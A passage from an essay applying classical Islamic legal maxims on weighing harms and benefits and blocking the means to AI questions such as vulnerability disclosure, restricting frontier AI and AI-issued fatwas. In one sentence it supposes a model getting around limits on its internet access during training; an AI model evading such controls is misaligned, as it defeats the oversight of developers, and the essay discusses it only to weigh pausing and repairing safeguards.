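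- **Severity** is itself in dispute. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Anthropic's model Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.
- **Certainty** is low on both sides. VulnCheck knows of attacks using only two of 442 publicly recorded flaws credited to Anthropic. This suggests that waiting is fairly safe, but also that publishing is. Many of the 442 probably had patches by the time they became public, so the figure is a poor guide to what would happen if Anthropic published unpatched flaws.

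A jurist could cite the Mejelle for waiting, by giving priority to reversibility, or for publishing, by giving priority to the number of people affected. The view of Abu Hanifa's pupils might favour waiting, since publishing is an act and waiting is an omission. However, under article 90, if one person digs a well in a public road and another drives an animal into it, only the second owes compensation. By analogy, the attacker would owe compensation and the publisher would not, although this does not show that publishing was right.

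The maxims are more useful for ruling out the extremes than for choosing between 30 and 90 days. They also give Anthropic a reason to reduce the harm whichever it chooses. If injury must be removed as far as possible, a company that can find thousands of flaws should also help repair them, for example by checking its reports and supplying patches. In its policy, Anthropic already promises to suggest fixes where possible and to send reports at a pace that maintainers can absorb.

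### Can a public danger justify closing a firm?

Disclosure burdens maintainers for the sake of everyone who uses their software. Article 26 can justify this, and jurists have used the same maxim to justify heavier burdens. Under it, an incompetent physician loses his livelihood, and a hoarder has to sell his stock at a reasonable price. Kamali adds that the law may restrict the dealings of a competent adult to protect the public. Financial ruin for the owners would therefore not be enough to rule out closing an AI company. If the company's product was likely to kill people, the two harms would be easy to rank, since life comes before wealth.

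The physician is a convenient example, though, because he is at fault for offering treatment he is not competent to give. A company that had followed every rule and then learned that its product was too dangerous to sell would be more like a landowner whose land is taken to build a mosque. According to Muhsin and colleagues, the fourteenth-century Maliki jurist al-Shatibi held that the authorities must give such a landowner other land or a suitable sum of money. By analogy, the state could close a blameless company but would have to compensate it, while a reckless company would have a much weaker claim to compensation.

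The state would also have to try smaller measures first. If withdrawing one model removed the danger, article 31 would count against closing the whole company, just as it counts against using a sword on the thief. Under article 23, something permissible only because of an excuse stops being permissible when the excuse disappears, so a ban would have to end once the product was safe.

A larger difficulty is deciding who counts as the public. Muhsin and colleagues define the public as the wider community or a large group, and a private party as one person or a small group. A physician and his patients fit these definitions well. An AI company may have a few thousand employees but hundreds of millions of users, some of whom rely on it for medical or legal help. Closing it to protect the public would therefore also harm a large group. Article 26 does not cover that case, so the jurist must again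 weigh the greater harm against the lesser, using the same unranked criteria.

The company could even use article 26 to defend itself. Muhsin and colleagues accept that scientists may sometimes do dangerous research on human subjects if the potential benefit to society outweighs the risk to individuals, and they do not mention consent there. A developer could likewise argue that a few users must bear the risks of an experimental system so that others can have new medicines. Article 26 supports this argument only if the system wards off a public injury, such as an epidemic, so it would not cover a system that just makes office work faster.

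There is also a limit on the harm anyone may impose on a few people to protect many. Muhsin and colleagues hold that nobody may kill an innocent person, even under duress, or kill a dying patient to use the organs to save others. Their account leaves little room for sacrificing some people to save a larger number, apart from al-Ghazali's disputed case of an enemy army that shelters behind captives. Article 26 is therefore much stronger authority for taking away a company's business than for letting the company risk its users' lives.

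## Does preventing harm come before securing benefit?

The maxims for ranking harms apply when some harm is unavoidable. Jurists have a separate maxim for cases where people could avoid a harm entirely by giving up a benefit, as when a town turns down a factory to avoid its smoke and loses the jobs it would have brought. This maxim, article 30 of the Mejelle, is that averting harm comes before securing benefit (*dar' al-mafasid*). Several leading classical jurists limited it to cases where the harm is at least as great as the benefit, a condition the short wording leaves out. Without that condition, the maxim seems to mean that people should do without any AI system that might cause serious damage, however useful it is.

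### The hadith on commands and prohibitions

The usual proof of the maxim is a hadith in which the Prophet tells people to avoid whatever he has forbidden and to do as much as they can of what he has commanded. Because ability limits the duty to follow commands but not the duty to obey prohibitions, defenders of the maxim infer that the law gives more weight to avoiding wrong than to doing good.

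IslamOnline's *The Maxim of Averting Harm before Securing Benefit, between Acceptance and Rejection* quotes a modern manual by Muhammad Sidqi that makes the same claim about the law's concerns. In one of Sidqi's examples, a woman who needs a ritual bath but has no screen to hide her from men must put the bath off. Merchants likewise may not trade in wine or drugs, whatever the profit. But Sidqi says only that averting harm usually comes first, and he makes an exception where the benefit outweighs the harm.

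In *Securing Benefits and Averting Harms*, the Moroccan scholar Ahmad al-Raysuni rejects the proof from the hadith. He argues that people can obey a prohibition by doing nothing, whatever their ability, while commands take effort and means that a person may lack. On this reading, the Prophet was allowing for what people can manage, and the hadith doesn't show that avoiding harm matters more. This seems right. A man with no money can't give alms but can still refrain from fraud, and that doesn't make alms unimportant.

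Al-Raysuni also has classical support. The Hanbali jurist Ibn Taymiyya, who died in 1328, gave 22 arguments that doing what God commands matters more than avoiding what He forbids. A century earlier, the theologian Fakhr al-Din al-Razi argued that if abstaining were the main purpose, God need not have created anybody. Ibn Taymiyya and his pupil Ibn al-Qayyim compared commands to food and prohibitions to medicine or a restricted diet. A sick person may have to put medicine first for a time, and al-Raysuni accepts that some harms are grave enough to take the same priority. He was writing about Islamic movements that spend their energy denouncing vice, and his essay takes no position on technology.

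Other jurists treated the priority of averting harm as settled. In *al-Ǧuz' al-rābiʻ*, a jurist tells pious people to give up a food that could help them in their worship, because some scholars had forbidden it. He adds that "our imams" agreed that averting harm comes before securing benefit. People can worship without the food, so they lose little by following the maxim here. It would be harder to accept if nothing else could provide the benefit.

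### The verse on wine and gambling

Jurists also rely on verse 2:219 of the Quran, which says that wine and gambling have some benefit for people but that their sin is greater than their benefit. Jaber and Aql (2005) give examples of the benefits and harms in *Conflict and Preference between Benefits and Harms in Islamic Legislation*. Wine traders profit and gamblers may win money, but drinkers lose their reason, gamblers come to hate each other, and both neglect their religious duties.

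The verse compares the harm with the benefit. If any harm were enough to condemn a thing, there would have been no need to mention that this harm was greater. The verse is therefore good evidence for forbidding what does more harm than good, but it gives no support for forbidding something whose benefit is greater.

Jaber and Aql find the same reasoning in the Prophet's conduct. When Abdullah ibn Ubayy, a leader of the hypocrites in Medina, threatened to drive the Muslims out, Umar ibn al-Khattab asked permission to kill him. The Prophet refused, so that people would not say that Muhammad killed his companions. Jaber and Aql think the execution would have had an obvious benefit, but that the Prophet gave it up because the resulting strife would have outweighed it.

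### Ibn Abd al-Salam's rule

Izz al-Din Ibn Abd al-Salam, a Shafi'i jurist who died in 1262, gave the fullest classical statement on this question. He observed that pure benefits and pure harms are rare, and cited the hadith that hardships surround paradise and desires surround hell. Hardships count as harms because they are painful, and pleasures count as benefits even when they lead to ruin. If almost every act contains some harm, a rule that always put preventing harm first would forbid almost everything.

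Ibn Abd al-Salam instead gave a rule for cases where nobody can secure the benefit and avoid the harm together. IslamOnline quotes it in full:

- If the harm is greater, avert it and accept the loss of the benefit.
- If the benefit is greater, secure it and put up with the harm.
- If they are equal, one may choose between them or suspend judgment.

He added that people may disagree about how great the harms are. Ibn Taymiyya held the same view of unequal cases. He argued, for example, that the law lets an army use catapults in an obligatory war even though the stones might kill women and children, whom soldiers are forbidden to kill deliberately. The rule can therefore permit severe harm as well as forbid it, depending on what a jurist weighs against it.

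Most modern authors still weigh harm against benefit. Muhsin and colleagues would stop an owner from using property when the harm to others exceeds the benefit. Jaber and Aql warn against reading the short maxim to mean that preventing harm always takes priority.

Ibn Abd al-Salam required people to look for a way to have both benefits before weighing one against the other, and Jaber and Aql extend this to avoiding both harms. They describe a pilgrim who has not yet said the night prayer and is running out of time to reach Arafat, where he must be present for his pilgrimage to count. Some jurists told him to stop and pray, and others told him to hurry on. Jaber and Aql think the better view is that he should pray while he walks. The Hanafis reverse this order and weigh first, so a Hanafi might reach a prohibition sooner.

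### When benefit and harm are equal

The short maxim matters most when benefit and harm are equal. Jaber and Aql say that jurists should then lean towards averting the harm. Ibn Abd al-Salam did not require this. He gave the example of a man with a diseased hand who fears cutting it off as much as keeping it, and said the man may do either.

IslamOnline also cites al-Zarkashi, a fourteenth-century Shafi'i, who recorded a dispute about whether the reason for a ruling remains valid when the ruling would also cause an equal or greater harm. Most jurists held that the harm invalidates the reason. They appealed to the priority of averting harm and to ordinary usage, since nobody calls a deal profitable if it costs as much as it earns. Al-Razi and the jurist al-Baydawi thought that the reason remains valid. Al-Zarkashi observed that neither side would act on it, because that would mean preferring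 the benefit to an equal harm without grounds, or accepting a greater harm. When benefit and harm are equal, then, the dispute was mostly theoretical. The thing in question isn't necessarily forbidden either, because if a benefit cannot justify a ruling, the jurist still has to look for another basis, such as the presumption of permissibility.

True ties are probably uncommon. Jaber and Aql suggest that benefit and harm usually seem equal only because the jurist hasn't yet discovered which is greater. For cases where the benefits and harms are hidden, they cite another statement by Ibn Abd al-Salam, that people should not proceed until a benefit appears that is free of harm or outweighs it. This is considerably more cautious than letting people choose. Applied to AI, it would put the burden of proof on the developer. That would conflict with the presumption of permissibility, unless the presumption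 covers only things with no serious sign of danger. But Ibn Abd al-Salam was recommending patience until the facts are clear, not a permanent ban.

Some jurists questioned whether benefit and harm are separate categories. Ibn Abd al-Salam had grouped all of the law under two headings, securing benefits and averting harms. Taj al-Din al-Subki, a chief judge of Damascus in the following century, remarked that one heading would do, because averting a harm is itself a benefit. He did not recommend this, because he thought reducing the law to so few principles was artificial. Al-Subki knew the earlier work well, and named Ibn Abd al-Salam as a predecessor in his own book of maxims (al-Rababah and al-Qudah, 2008, *Imam al-Subki's Method in "al-Ashbah wa al-Naza'ir"*).

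The remark is a problem for anyone who always puts averting harm first. If averting a harm is one way of securing a benefit, following the maxim means putting one benefit before another, and they still need a reason to think it is the larger. Jaber and Aql add the converse, that wasting a benefit is a harm. Whether we call a loss a "harm" or a "missed benefit" may then be only a choice of words.

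### The Yaqeen Institute's version

Contemporary jurists call this kind of weighing the jurisprudence of balancing, or *fiqh al-muwazanat*. It has become a subject in its own right, and Umm al-Qura University in Mecca organised a conference on it, for which Khattab wrote *Rules for Working with the Jurisprudence of Balancing*. In June 2026 the Yaqeen Institute published an application to AI by AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues (2026), *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence*. They exclude anything that the law clearly prohibits, since no benefit can rescue it, and divide the remaining cases into three kinds:

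- **Benefit against benefit.** A Muslim school can afford either AI tutoring or AI tools for preserving Arabic.
- **Harm against harm.** A government must either ban facial recognition, which may hamper the search for missing children, or allow it and risk the kind of surveillance that China has used against the Uyghurs.
- **Benefit against harm.** The same social media algorithm connects Muslims with distant scholars and spreads misinformation about Islam.

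AbuTaleb and colleagues put most uses of AI in the last group. They set five conditions for weighing harm against benefit properly. Jurists must know the objectives and maxims of the law, check that an AI system belongs to the classical category they want to apply, and understand how the technology works in practice. They must also consider its long-term consequences and decide which problems deserve priority. Each condition has classical roots, but AbuTaleb and colleagues say that the list of five is modern.

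The first condition includes a strong form of the priority maxim. If an AI application offers benefits but carries significant risks of harm, they write, Islamic law puts preventing the harm first, even at the cost of the benefits. Their example is a system that might improve children's education but also expose them to harmful content. This is stronger than Ibn Abd al-Salam's rule because it doesn't compare the harm with the benefit, and it treats a risk of harm as if it were the harm itself. A school library also carries some risk of exposing a child to unsuitable material, but few jurists would close it. Limiting the rule to "significant" risks helps a little, but it still doesn't weigh the risk against what the children would learn.

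The strong wording is probably shorthand, because elsewhere in the paper AbuTaleb and colleagues quote the verse on wine as the model for weighing benefit and harm, and they weigh the two in their own case study. They rank definite harms above speculative benefits. They do not rank a definite benefit against a speculative harm, although they would allow restrictions on harms that are not certain. Disputes about the most powerful AI systems often involve this second pair.

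In their case study, AbuTaleb and colleagues ask whether AI may issue fatwas. The benefits include access for Muslims who live far from any scholar, faster research, and consistent answers on settled questions. As evidence of harm, they cite tests from early 2024 in which legal AI tools invented material in 17 to 34 percent of their answers. They accept that newer models rarely make up citations, but they think these models still apply precedents to the wrong circumstances, and that these errors are harder to catch because they look plausible. They also worry that people will stop consulting living scholars, and that nobody can be held accountable for an opaque system's reasoning.

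The answer depends largely on how they classify the benefit. They treat wider access as an improvement rather than a necessity, and correct religious guidance as part of preserving religion, the highest of the law's objectives, so preventing the harm easily takes priority. But they also say that for many Muslims in minority communities, the alternative to an AI answer is no answer. A recent convert who cannot find anyone to explain how to pray has a more serious need than their classification suggests.

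AbuTaleb and colleagues reach a milder conclusion than their short maxim suggests. They forbid AI to issue fatwas independently, to reason about new questions or to apply rules to someone's personal circumstances. They allow it to retrieve settled rulings, to help scholars with research and, with clear warnings, to teach, so the convert could still learn how to pray. Committees of scholars and engineers would check each tool before use and review its updates. This proposal keeps much of the benefit and removes the most dangerous use, so it resembles the case of the pilgrim who prays while walking more than it resembles giving up the benefit for safety.

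### An argument for restricting frontier AI

No known fatwa uses the priority maxim to decide whether companies may build frontier AI. A jurist who wanted to restrict it could argue as follows:

1. Frontier AI threatens harm.
2. The harm is at least as great as the benefit.
3. Nobody can have the benefit without the harm.
4. Therefore the authorities should restrict frontier AI.

On the Yaqeen paper's short wording, the claim that frontier AI threatens significant harm would almost be enough to put preventing harm first. Under Ibn Abd al-Salam's rule, the jurist also has to show that the harm can't be separated from the benefit and that it is greater than the benefit, since he let people choose when the two were equal.

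Frontier AI clearly threatens some harm, but so does nearly every useful thing. A jurist may also count a catastrophe that has never happened only if it is likely enough, and how likely a harm must be is a separate dispute.

### What a restriction would cost

The claim that the harm is at least as great as the benefit is much harder to defend, partly because the benefits can include saving lives. AbuTaleb and colleagues would judge an AI tool for medical diagnosis by how well it serves the preservation of life. Suppose such a tool recognised serious illnesses more often than a hospital's own doctors did. A correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee a cure, but doing without the tool would leave some sick people with the wrong diagnosis.

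A critic of restriction can therefore argue that a lost cure is also a harm. Jaber and Aql's remark that wasting a benefit is a harm supports this, and it greatly weakens the priority maxim in medicine. The maxim works best when the benefit is money or convenience, as with the wine merchant's profits. When lives are at stake on both sides, a jurist is choosing between harms and should not give one less weight because it is called a "missed benefit".

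Jaber and Aql offer a further test of whether a loss can be replaced. If a man at prayer sees a blind person about to walk into danger, he must stop and help, because he can make up the prayer later but nobody can bring back a life. Much of what frontier AI offers could be delayed with little loss, such as a better office assistant that arrives next year instead of this year. But a patient who dies during the delay cannot be brought back, and neither can the victims of an AI disaster. The test gives a good reason to delay conveniences for the sake of safety, but it cannot settle a conflict between patients now and possible victims later.

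The jurist also has to weigh the benefit that the rule would actually prevent. If the diagnostic tool already exists, a rule against training more powerful models need not take it away, but it would prevent the extra help that the next model would give. The tool's success would therefore be a strong reason not to ban AI from medicine, but a weaker reason not to slow frontier development.

Developers' promises of future cures also deserve some caution. Jaber and Aql hold that a guardian who invests an orphan's money must prefer a certain profit to a larger but uncertain one. By analogy, a diagnosis that a system can make today should count for more than a cancer cure that a company hopes its next model will find. The same discount would apply to uncertain harms, so it doesn't always favour the developer's critics.

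### Separating the benefit from the harm

The obvious reply to the claim that benefit and harm come together is that safeguards might separate them. If a developer can keep the benefit and remove the harm, Ibn Abd al-Salam's rule does not require weighing one against the other.

A developer can also pause a project without giving it up. If a model got around the limits on its internet access during training, the developer could stop the training, repair the controls and start again. This would delay the model's benefits but not lose them. A jurist who first looked for a way to keep both the benefit and the safety would prefer this to a ban, provided the repaired controls worked.

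But a pause of this kind comes only after a safeguard has failed, which is good enough if people can correct the failure. If they can't, the pause comes too late, and a jurist would want evidence before training starts that the safeguard works.

Some dangers are also harder to separate from the benefits than others. Cutting off internet access limits what a model might do during training, but it does not stop a customer from misusing the model after release. A model that understands viruses well enough to help design a vaccine may also be able to help someone design a weapon, and removing the knowledge would remove the benefit too. Even then, a developer could limit who uses the model. Sidqi's manual, *Al-Wajeez fi Iydah Qawaid al-Fiqh al-Kulliyah*, records a rule that would support such an exception. A doctor may look at parts of a patient's body that others may not see, because the benefit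 outweighs the reason for the prohibition. Likewise, vetted laboratories might be allowed to use a system that the public could not.

Al-Shatibi went further and allowed people to pursue important goods even when they could not remove every wrong that came with them. He gave the example of a man who wants to marry when honest work is scarce and may end up supporting his family with doubtful earnings. The man may still marry, because forbidding it would put an end to marriage, which would be worse. He must avoid wrongdoing as far as he can without undue hardship. A developer could cite this reasoning in favour of building medical AI with imperfect safeguards. It would be a poor defence of a system that offers only entertainment, because al-Shatibi was speaking of things that religion and welfare depend on.

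### If another developer would go ahead

A developer might accept the whole argument and still refuse to stop, saying that a competitor would build the same system anyway. The maxim requires people to give up a benefit to avert a harm, but if the harm will happen regardless, giving up the benefit does not avert it.

A wine merchant could not excuse his trade by pointing to another wine shop next door, because a clear text forbids wine. The case against frontier AI instead rests on a comparison of harm and benefit, which competitors' actions can change. A developer who used the same excuse would have to show that competitors would build an equally dangerous system just as soon. This is often doubtful, because a rival may be slower or more careful, and one company's success can encourage the others to hurry.

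AbuTaleb and colleagues acknowledge that competition discourages restraint, and cite Anthropic's retreat from safety limits it had adopted unilaterally. They also insist that developers answer for foreseeable harm to God as well as to the courts, and quote the Prophet's saying that each person is a shepherd responsible for a flock. On that view, a rival's recklessness would not excuse an engineer's own. But it might still affect what the engineer ought to do, if staying in the field with better safeguards would keep people safer than leaving it to the rival.

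The objection is weakest against a rule that binds every developer, because it also stops the competitor. A government can impose such a rule on companies within its borders, but only an agreement between states could extend it to the rest.

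## Blocking the means to harm, and why the schools disagreed about it

An act that is lawful and harmless in itself can still lead to harm, often through someone else's choice. For example, a farmer sells grapes and the buyer makes wine. Blocking the means (*sadd al-dhara'i*) is forbidding such an act because of what it leads to. Malikis and Hanbalis count this as a source of law. Hanafis and Shafi'is generally do not, although they forbid many of the same acts. Ibn Hazm, the eleventh-century jurist who did the most to defend the Zahiri school, rejected it altogether.

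### The act, the result and the link

The Arabic word for a means, *dhari'a*, once referred to a camel that a hunter hid behind to get close to his prey. *The Shining Star on the Rule of Blocking the Means*, by Ismail Abd al-Rahman, gives this origin and collects the classical definitions. The eleventh-century Maliki al-Baji defined a means as something that looks permissible but that people use to reach a forbidden act. Al-Qurtubi, a thirteenth-century Maliki, defined it as something not forbidden in itself that makes a person fear falling into what is forbidden. Al-Baji's wording suggests that someone is using the act to reach the forbidden one, while al-Qurtubi's requires only a fear that it will lead there.

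The definitions have three parts: a lawful act, a bad result, and a link between them. Jurists have argued about each part.

Most definitions of blocking the means require the act to be lawful, but Abd al-Rahman would drop this condition. He points to a hadith in which the Prophet counts insulting one's own parents as a grave sin. His listeners ask how anyone could do that, and he explains that when a man insults another man's father, the other man insults his in return. Insulting another man's father was already wrong, and the insult it provokes makes it worse.

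The twelfth-century Maliki Ibn al-Arabi held that jurists should block a means only if a text forbids what it leads to. He was explaining why Malik let a guardian buy an orphan's property, which seems to invite cheating. He answered that God had left this matter to the guardian's conscience, and jurists should not take back a trust that God had given. *The Tenth Source*, an account of Malik's legal method, replies that Maliki books in practice call for blocking whatever usually leads to harm, whether or not a specific text forbids it. This broader view matters much more for new problems, because it lets the doctrine reach harms that no text mentions, while Ibn al-Arabi's view limits it to protecting existing prohibitions.

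The link between the act and the harm is the hardest part, because few acts lead to harm every time. Jurists disputed how likely the harm must be, and al-Shatibi worked out a scale for this. They also disagreed about what kind of link counts. *The Disagreement of Legal Theorists over the Degrees of Leading to Harm* (Amina al-Shaykh and Qutb al-Raysuni, 2026) quotes a passage in which Ibn Taymiyya kept the word "means" for something that leads to a forbidden act, and called anything that leads to another kind of harm a "cause". Selling a weapon to a murderer would be a means in his sense, but digging a hole that someone falls into by accident would be a cause, although other jurists use the hole as an example of a means.

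An act can be forbidden for its consequences even if the person doing it means well. *The Tenth Source* explains that God judges intentions in the next world, while legal rulings in this world depend mainly on results. It gives the example of a trader who cuts his prices to ruin a competitor. He sins by intending the harm, but no judge will cancel his sales, because his customers benefit from the lower prices.

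### What the two verses prove

Defenders of the doctrine usually start with two verses of the Quran. In verse 2:104, God tells the believers to say *unzurna* ("look at us") to the Prophet instead of *ra'ina* ("attend to us"). According to the story Abd al-Rahman retells, the Muslims meant *ra'ina* respectfully, but it sounded like an insult in the speech of the Jews of Medina, and some of them began saying it to the Prophet's face and laughing about it among themselves.

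The verse is good evidence that an expression can be forbidden when other people are exploiting it, even if the speaker's intentions are innocent. It is weaker evidence for forbidding something because people might exploit it one day, since here the abuse had already begun. The prohibition also imposed almost no burden, because the believers had another word that meant nearly the same thing and nobody lost a livelihood by switching to it.

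In verse 6:108 God tells the believers not to insult the gods that idolaters call upon, in case the idolaters insult God in return. This comes closer to the doctrine, because the harm is in the future and other people would commit it. God tells Muslims not to provoke the blasphemy even though the idolaters would be answerable for it. *Grant of the All-Knowing in Explaining the Attainment of the Objective*, a commentary on a collection of hadith, adds that Muslims gained more by holding back than by insulting the idols.

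But the danger was not remote. *The Tenth Source* reports that the idolaters had threatened to curse God unless the Muslims stopped cursing their gods. The feared result was also one of the gravest sins a Muslim can imagine, and the believers gave up only insults to prevent it. A jurist who relies on this verse to forbid something valuable because of a moderate chance of a moderate harm goes well beyond what the verse supports.

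God issued the prohibitions in both verses, so a critic can accept them without conceding that a jurist may also block a means. Defenders usually answer that the pattern occurs too often to be accidental, and Ibn al-Qayyim collected 99 proofs. For instance, the Prophet forbade lenders to accept gifts from their debtors, since a gift could become payment for extra time. He also gave up a plan to rebuild the Kaaba on Abraham's foundations because the Meccans were recent converts and he feared for their faith.

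The Companions' rulings are better evidence on this point, because in these cases people blocked the means. Uthman, the third caliph, let a woman inherit from a husband who had divorced her irrevocably during his last illness. Divorce is lawful, but a dying man could use it to disinherit his wife, and Uthman ruled on that possibility without needing proof that this husband intended it. This ruling will not persuade everybody, since jurists disagree about how far a Companion's opinion binds later generations.

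Some of the other proofs are poor. Al-Ahidab (2026), in *Blocking Excuses in Dealing with Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, accepts the doctrine but rejects as evidence a hadith often cited for it, in which the Prophet condemns Jews who were forbidden animal fat and so melted it down and sold it. They were evading a prohibition, whereas the doctrine concerns innocent acts that lead to harm. The same objection applies to the story of the fishermen who trapped fish on the Sabbath and collected them on Sunday (7:163), which Abd al-Rahman accepts as proof.

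### Wells, grapes and two ways of sorting means

Al-Qarafi, the thirteenth-century Maliki, sorted means by whether jurists agree about them:

- **Means that all jurists block.** Nobody may dig a well in a public road when he knows or believes that people will fall into it, put poison in people's food, or insult idols in front of someone known to insult God in reply.
- **Means that no jurist blocks.** People may grow grapes even though some grapes become wine, and may live close to one another even though some neighbours commit fornication.
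- **Disputed means.** The main example is a kind of credit sale that can conceal a loan at interest. Al-Qarafi also mentions talking with women.

The list is a useful record of opinion but does not explain why a well belongs in one class and a vineyard in another. Muhammad al-Tahir Ibn Ashur, a Tunisian jurist who died in 1973, suggested that al-Qarafi was comparing the good in the act with the harm in its outcome. The examples fit this explanation. A ban on vineyards would deprive everyone of grapes and raisins to stop a minority from making wine, while a ban on digging in the road would be a small burden, because the owner can dig somewhere else. Al-Shaykh and al-Raysuni think al-Qarafi's standard was how certain one is that the harm will follow. His examples fit that explanation too, since the well is both more dangerous than the vineyard and easier to give up.

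Ibn al-Qayyim, a Hanbali, used intention and result instead of agreement. His classes appear below with examples from Abd al-Rahman.

| Type of act | Examples | Ibn al-Qayyim's ruling |
|---|---|---|
| It leads to harm by its nature | Drinking wine, which leads to drunkenness | Forbidden or disliked, depending on the harm |
| It is lawful, but someone uses it to reach a harm | Marrying a divorced woman only so that her first husband can take her back | Forbidden |
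| It is lawful and nobody intends harm, but it usually leads to harm that outweighs its benefit | Insulting idols among their worshippers | Forbidden |
| It is lawful and may lead to harm, but its benefit is greater | Looking at a woman one hopes to marry; telling a tyrant the truth | Allowed, recommended or obligatory, depending on the benefit |

*Theory and Application of Sadd al-Dhara'i' (Blocking the Means) in Shafi'iyya School* (Salleh, Kashim and colleagues, 2019) records that the Egyptian jurist Muhammad Abu Zahra objected to the first class. He argued that drinking wine is itself one of the evils the law exists to prevent, not a lawful act that leads to one, so there is no means to block.

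The table also has no obvious place for an act that very rarely leads to harm but leads to enormous harm when it does. The third class covers acts whose harm is both usual and greater than the benefit, and the fourth covers acts whose benefit is greater than the harm.

### A loan made of two sales

The longest argument between the schools concerns a pair of sales known as *bay' al-ina*. Suppose a merchant sells a bale of cloth for 120 dinars, payable in a year. The buyer takes the cloth and sells it back to the merchant for 100 dinars in cash. The merchant has his cloth back, and the buyer has 100 dinars but must pay 120 in a year.

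With or without the cloth, the merchant has handed over 100 dinars and will receive 120 a year later, which is a loan at 20% interest. Jurists agree that a loan made openly on those terms is *riba*, or usury, which the Quran forbids. If the merchant had bought the cloth back for 120, he would have gained nothing and there would be no usury to conceal. Al-Qarafi's own example is harsher. A merchant sells goods for ten dirhams on a month's credit and buys them back for five, which doubles his money within the month.

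Malikis and Hanbalis forbid the pair of sales, although each sale would be valid alone. Al-Qarafi summarises Malik's view as looking at the money that changes hands, with the merchant paying out five now and getting back ten at the end of the month.

*The Tenth Source* gives three reasons for Malik's position. First, people used these sales to get around the ban on usury so often that a jurist had to take precautions, even if most such sales were honest. Second, the presumption that trade is permissible conflicted with the duty to protect people from harm, and the duty outweighed it because abuses were so common. Third, the Prophet had forbidden things that only sometimes lead to wrong, such as a man being alone with an unrelated woman.

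Malik's rule will also restrict honest people. Suppose the buyer really wanted the cloth, but his shop burned down the next day and only the merchant was willing to buy the cloth back. The rule would stop him from selling it, even though he never meant to borrow money.

Al-Shatibi defends the rule by arguing that intention is hidden and a judge cannot measure it, so the law has to use a visible sign instead. If people often use these sales to lend at interest, the sale itself can serve as that sign, even though it will sometimes be wrong. The law similarly lets a traveller break the Ramadan fast whether or not the journey is tiring. But an error seems worse when the law takes away a freedom to trade, as Malik's rule does, than when it relaxes a duty to fast. Abdullah Draz, a modern editor of al-Shatibi, found this part of the argument unclear and thought it did not answer the other side.

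Ibn Ashur explains Malik somewhat differently. In his account, two traders with bad intentions would not have justified a general rule, but once the practice had spread, the harm that the ban on usury was meant to prevent had returned under another name. This seems to be the best version of the Maliki case because it does not require treating any particular buyer as a liar. It also makes the prohibition depend on how people in a given society behave.

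### Al-Shafi'i and the sword

Al-Shafi'i, who founded the school named after him and died in 820, would uphold both sales. He held that only a contract's own terms can make it void, not anything that happens before or after it, or a claim that it is a means to wrongdoing or that the parties meant badly. For example, he held that if a man buys a sword intending to kill someone with it, the purchase is valid even though the intention is wicked.

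Al-Shafi'i took this position because, as Salleh and colleagues quote him, judgments follow what is apparent, and only God knows the unseen. On this view, a judge who punishes people for hidden motives takes over a role that belongs to God. Al-Shafi'i did not approve of lending at interest through a sale, and thought two people who intended it would still answer for it to God, but he would not convict them on suspicion.

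The sword is a strong example because the seller may know nothing of the buyer's plan. If bad intentions cancelled sales, an honest smith could lose his money because of what the buyer intended. In the resale, by contrast, both parties know that the cloth is coming back, and the judge can see that it did. A jurist could therefore accept everything al-Shafi'i wrote about unseen motives and still conclude that these two sales, agreed together, amount to one loan. Al-Shafi'i would reply that they are two contracts and that whether each is valid must be judged separately.

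Abd al-Rahman nevertheless finds several passages in which al-Shafi'i seems to block a means. Al-Shafi'i wrote that just rulers should not enlist non-Muslims against Muslim rebels, because he would not give non-Muslims a means of killing Muslims. He also held that a man who kills someone and then claims the victim had forfeited his life by a crime faces retaliation unless he has witnesses, since otherwise anyone with a grudge could commit murder and accuse the dead man afterwards.

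The most disputed passage concerns water. The Prophet forbade people to hold back surplus water in order to keep others off the pasture around it, since herds cannot graze where they cannot drink. Al-Shafi'i remarked that the means to lawful and unlawful things resemble those things. Ibn al-Rif'a, a Shafi'i who died in 1310, took this as support for the doctrine. Another Shafi'i answered that withholding the water necessarily withholds the pasture and so is itself a forbidden act, whereas the Malikis want to block acts that only might lead to a wrong.

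The two differ, although Abd al-Rahman sees no difference. Forbidding a means that always leads to harm takes nothing away from innocent users, because there are none, but some people do use credit sales innocently. Taqi al-Din al-Subki, a fourteenth-century Shafi'i, described the extreme case, in which a jurist forbids something certainly harmless because it is mixed up with harmful things. Even Abd al-Rahman says this goes too far.

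### The Hanafis

According to his pupil Muhammad al-Shaybani, Abu Hanifa said there is "no good in" buying goods, taking possession of them and selling them back to the seller for less before paying the price. Yet writers often place Abu Hanifa beside al-Shafi'i, and *The Tenth Source* says that both men allowed the disputed credit sales.

If that report is accurate, Abu Hanifa would also have objected to the merchant's cloth deal. His condition that the buyer has not yet paid makes sense, because a buyer who has paid the 120 owes nothing, so buying the cloth back from him for 100 could not hide a loan. Al-Shatibi knew of a report that Abu Hanifa agreed with Malik about these sales, though not about all the details.

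The Hanafis do not list blocking the means among the sources of law. According to Al-Ahidab, they and the Shafi'is hold that a permissible act stays permissible until some other legal proof forbids it. A Hanafi can therefore reject the resale without accepting a general power to forbid whatever leads to harm.

### Ibn Hazm on forbidding by suspicion

Ibn Hazm's objection went much further than al-Shafi'i's. He relied on verse 6:119, which other jurists cite for the presumption of permissibility. He argued that acts that merely lead to something forbidden remain lawful because they are not among the prohibitions God has set out in detail. He also argued that forbidding an act for fear of something that has not happened yet is judging by suspicion. For this he cited God's words that conjecture is no substitute for truth (53:28) and the Prophet's warning that suspicion is the falsest kind of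 talk. Finally, he argued that a jurist who forbids such acts attributes a contradiction to the Prophet, who declared them permissible.

Some of these objections are easier to answer than others. Abd al-Rahman replies that most rulings rest on probability, because judges rely on witnesses who might be lying. The suspicion the Quran condemns is the kind that comes from prejudice or that people bring into matters of belief. There is also no contradiction if permission to do something always depended on its not leading to a wrong.

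He is less convincing on verse 6:119. He points out that insulting idols was lawful until God forbade it as a means to blasphemy. Ibn Hazm could agree and reply that a means becomes forbidden only when God forbids it. He could say the same of all 99 texts in Ibn al-Qayyim's collection, which would then support 99 prohibitions without allowing a jurist to add another. The disagreement is about whether a jurist may infer a principle from many cases. Ibn Hazm also rejected analogy, so a jurist who accepts it has much less reason to follow him here.

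An objection also came from inside the Hanbali school. Ibn Aqil (d. 1119) noticed that the law often takes risks to avoid injustice. It drops severe punishments when there is doubt, even though some guilty people will escape and may offend again. It would not do this if its aim were to prevent every possible wrong. Abd al-Rahman answers that blocking a means is a duty only when the harm is certain, and otherwise a matter of caution. That concedes a good deal, since the harm is almost never certain in the cases people argue about.

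### How much of the dispute is verbal?

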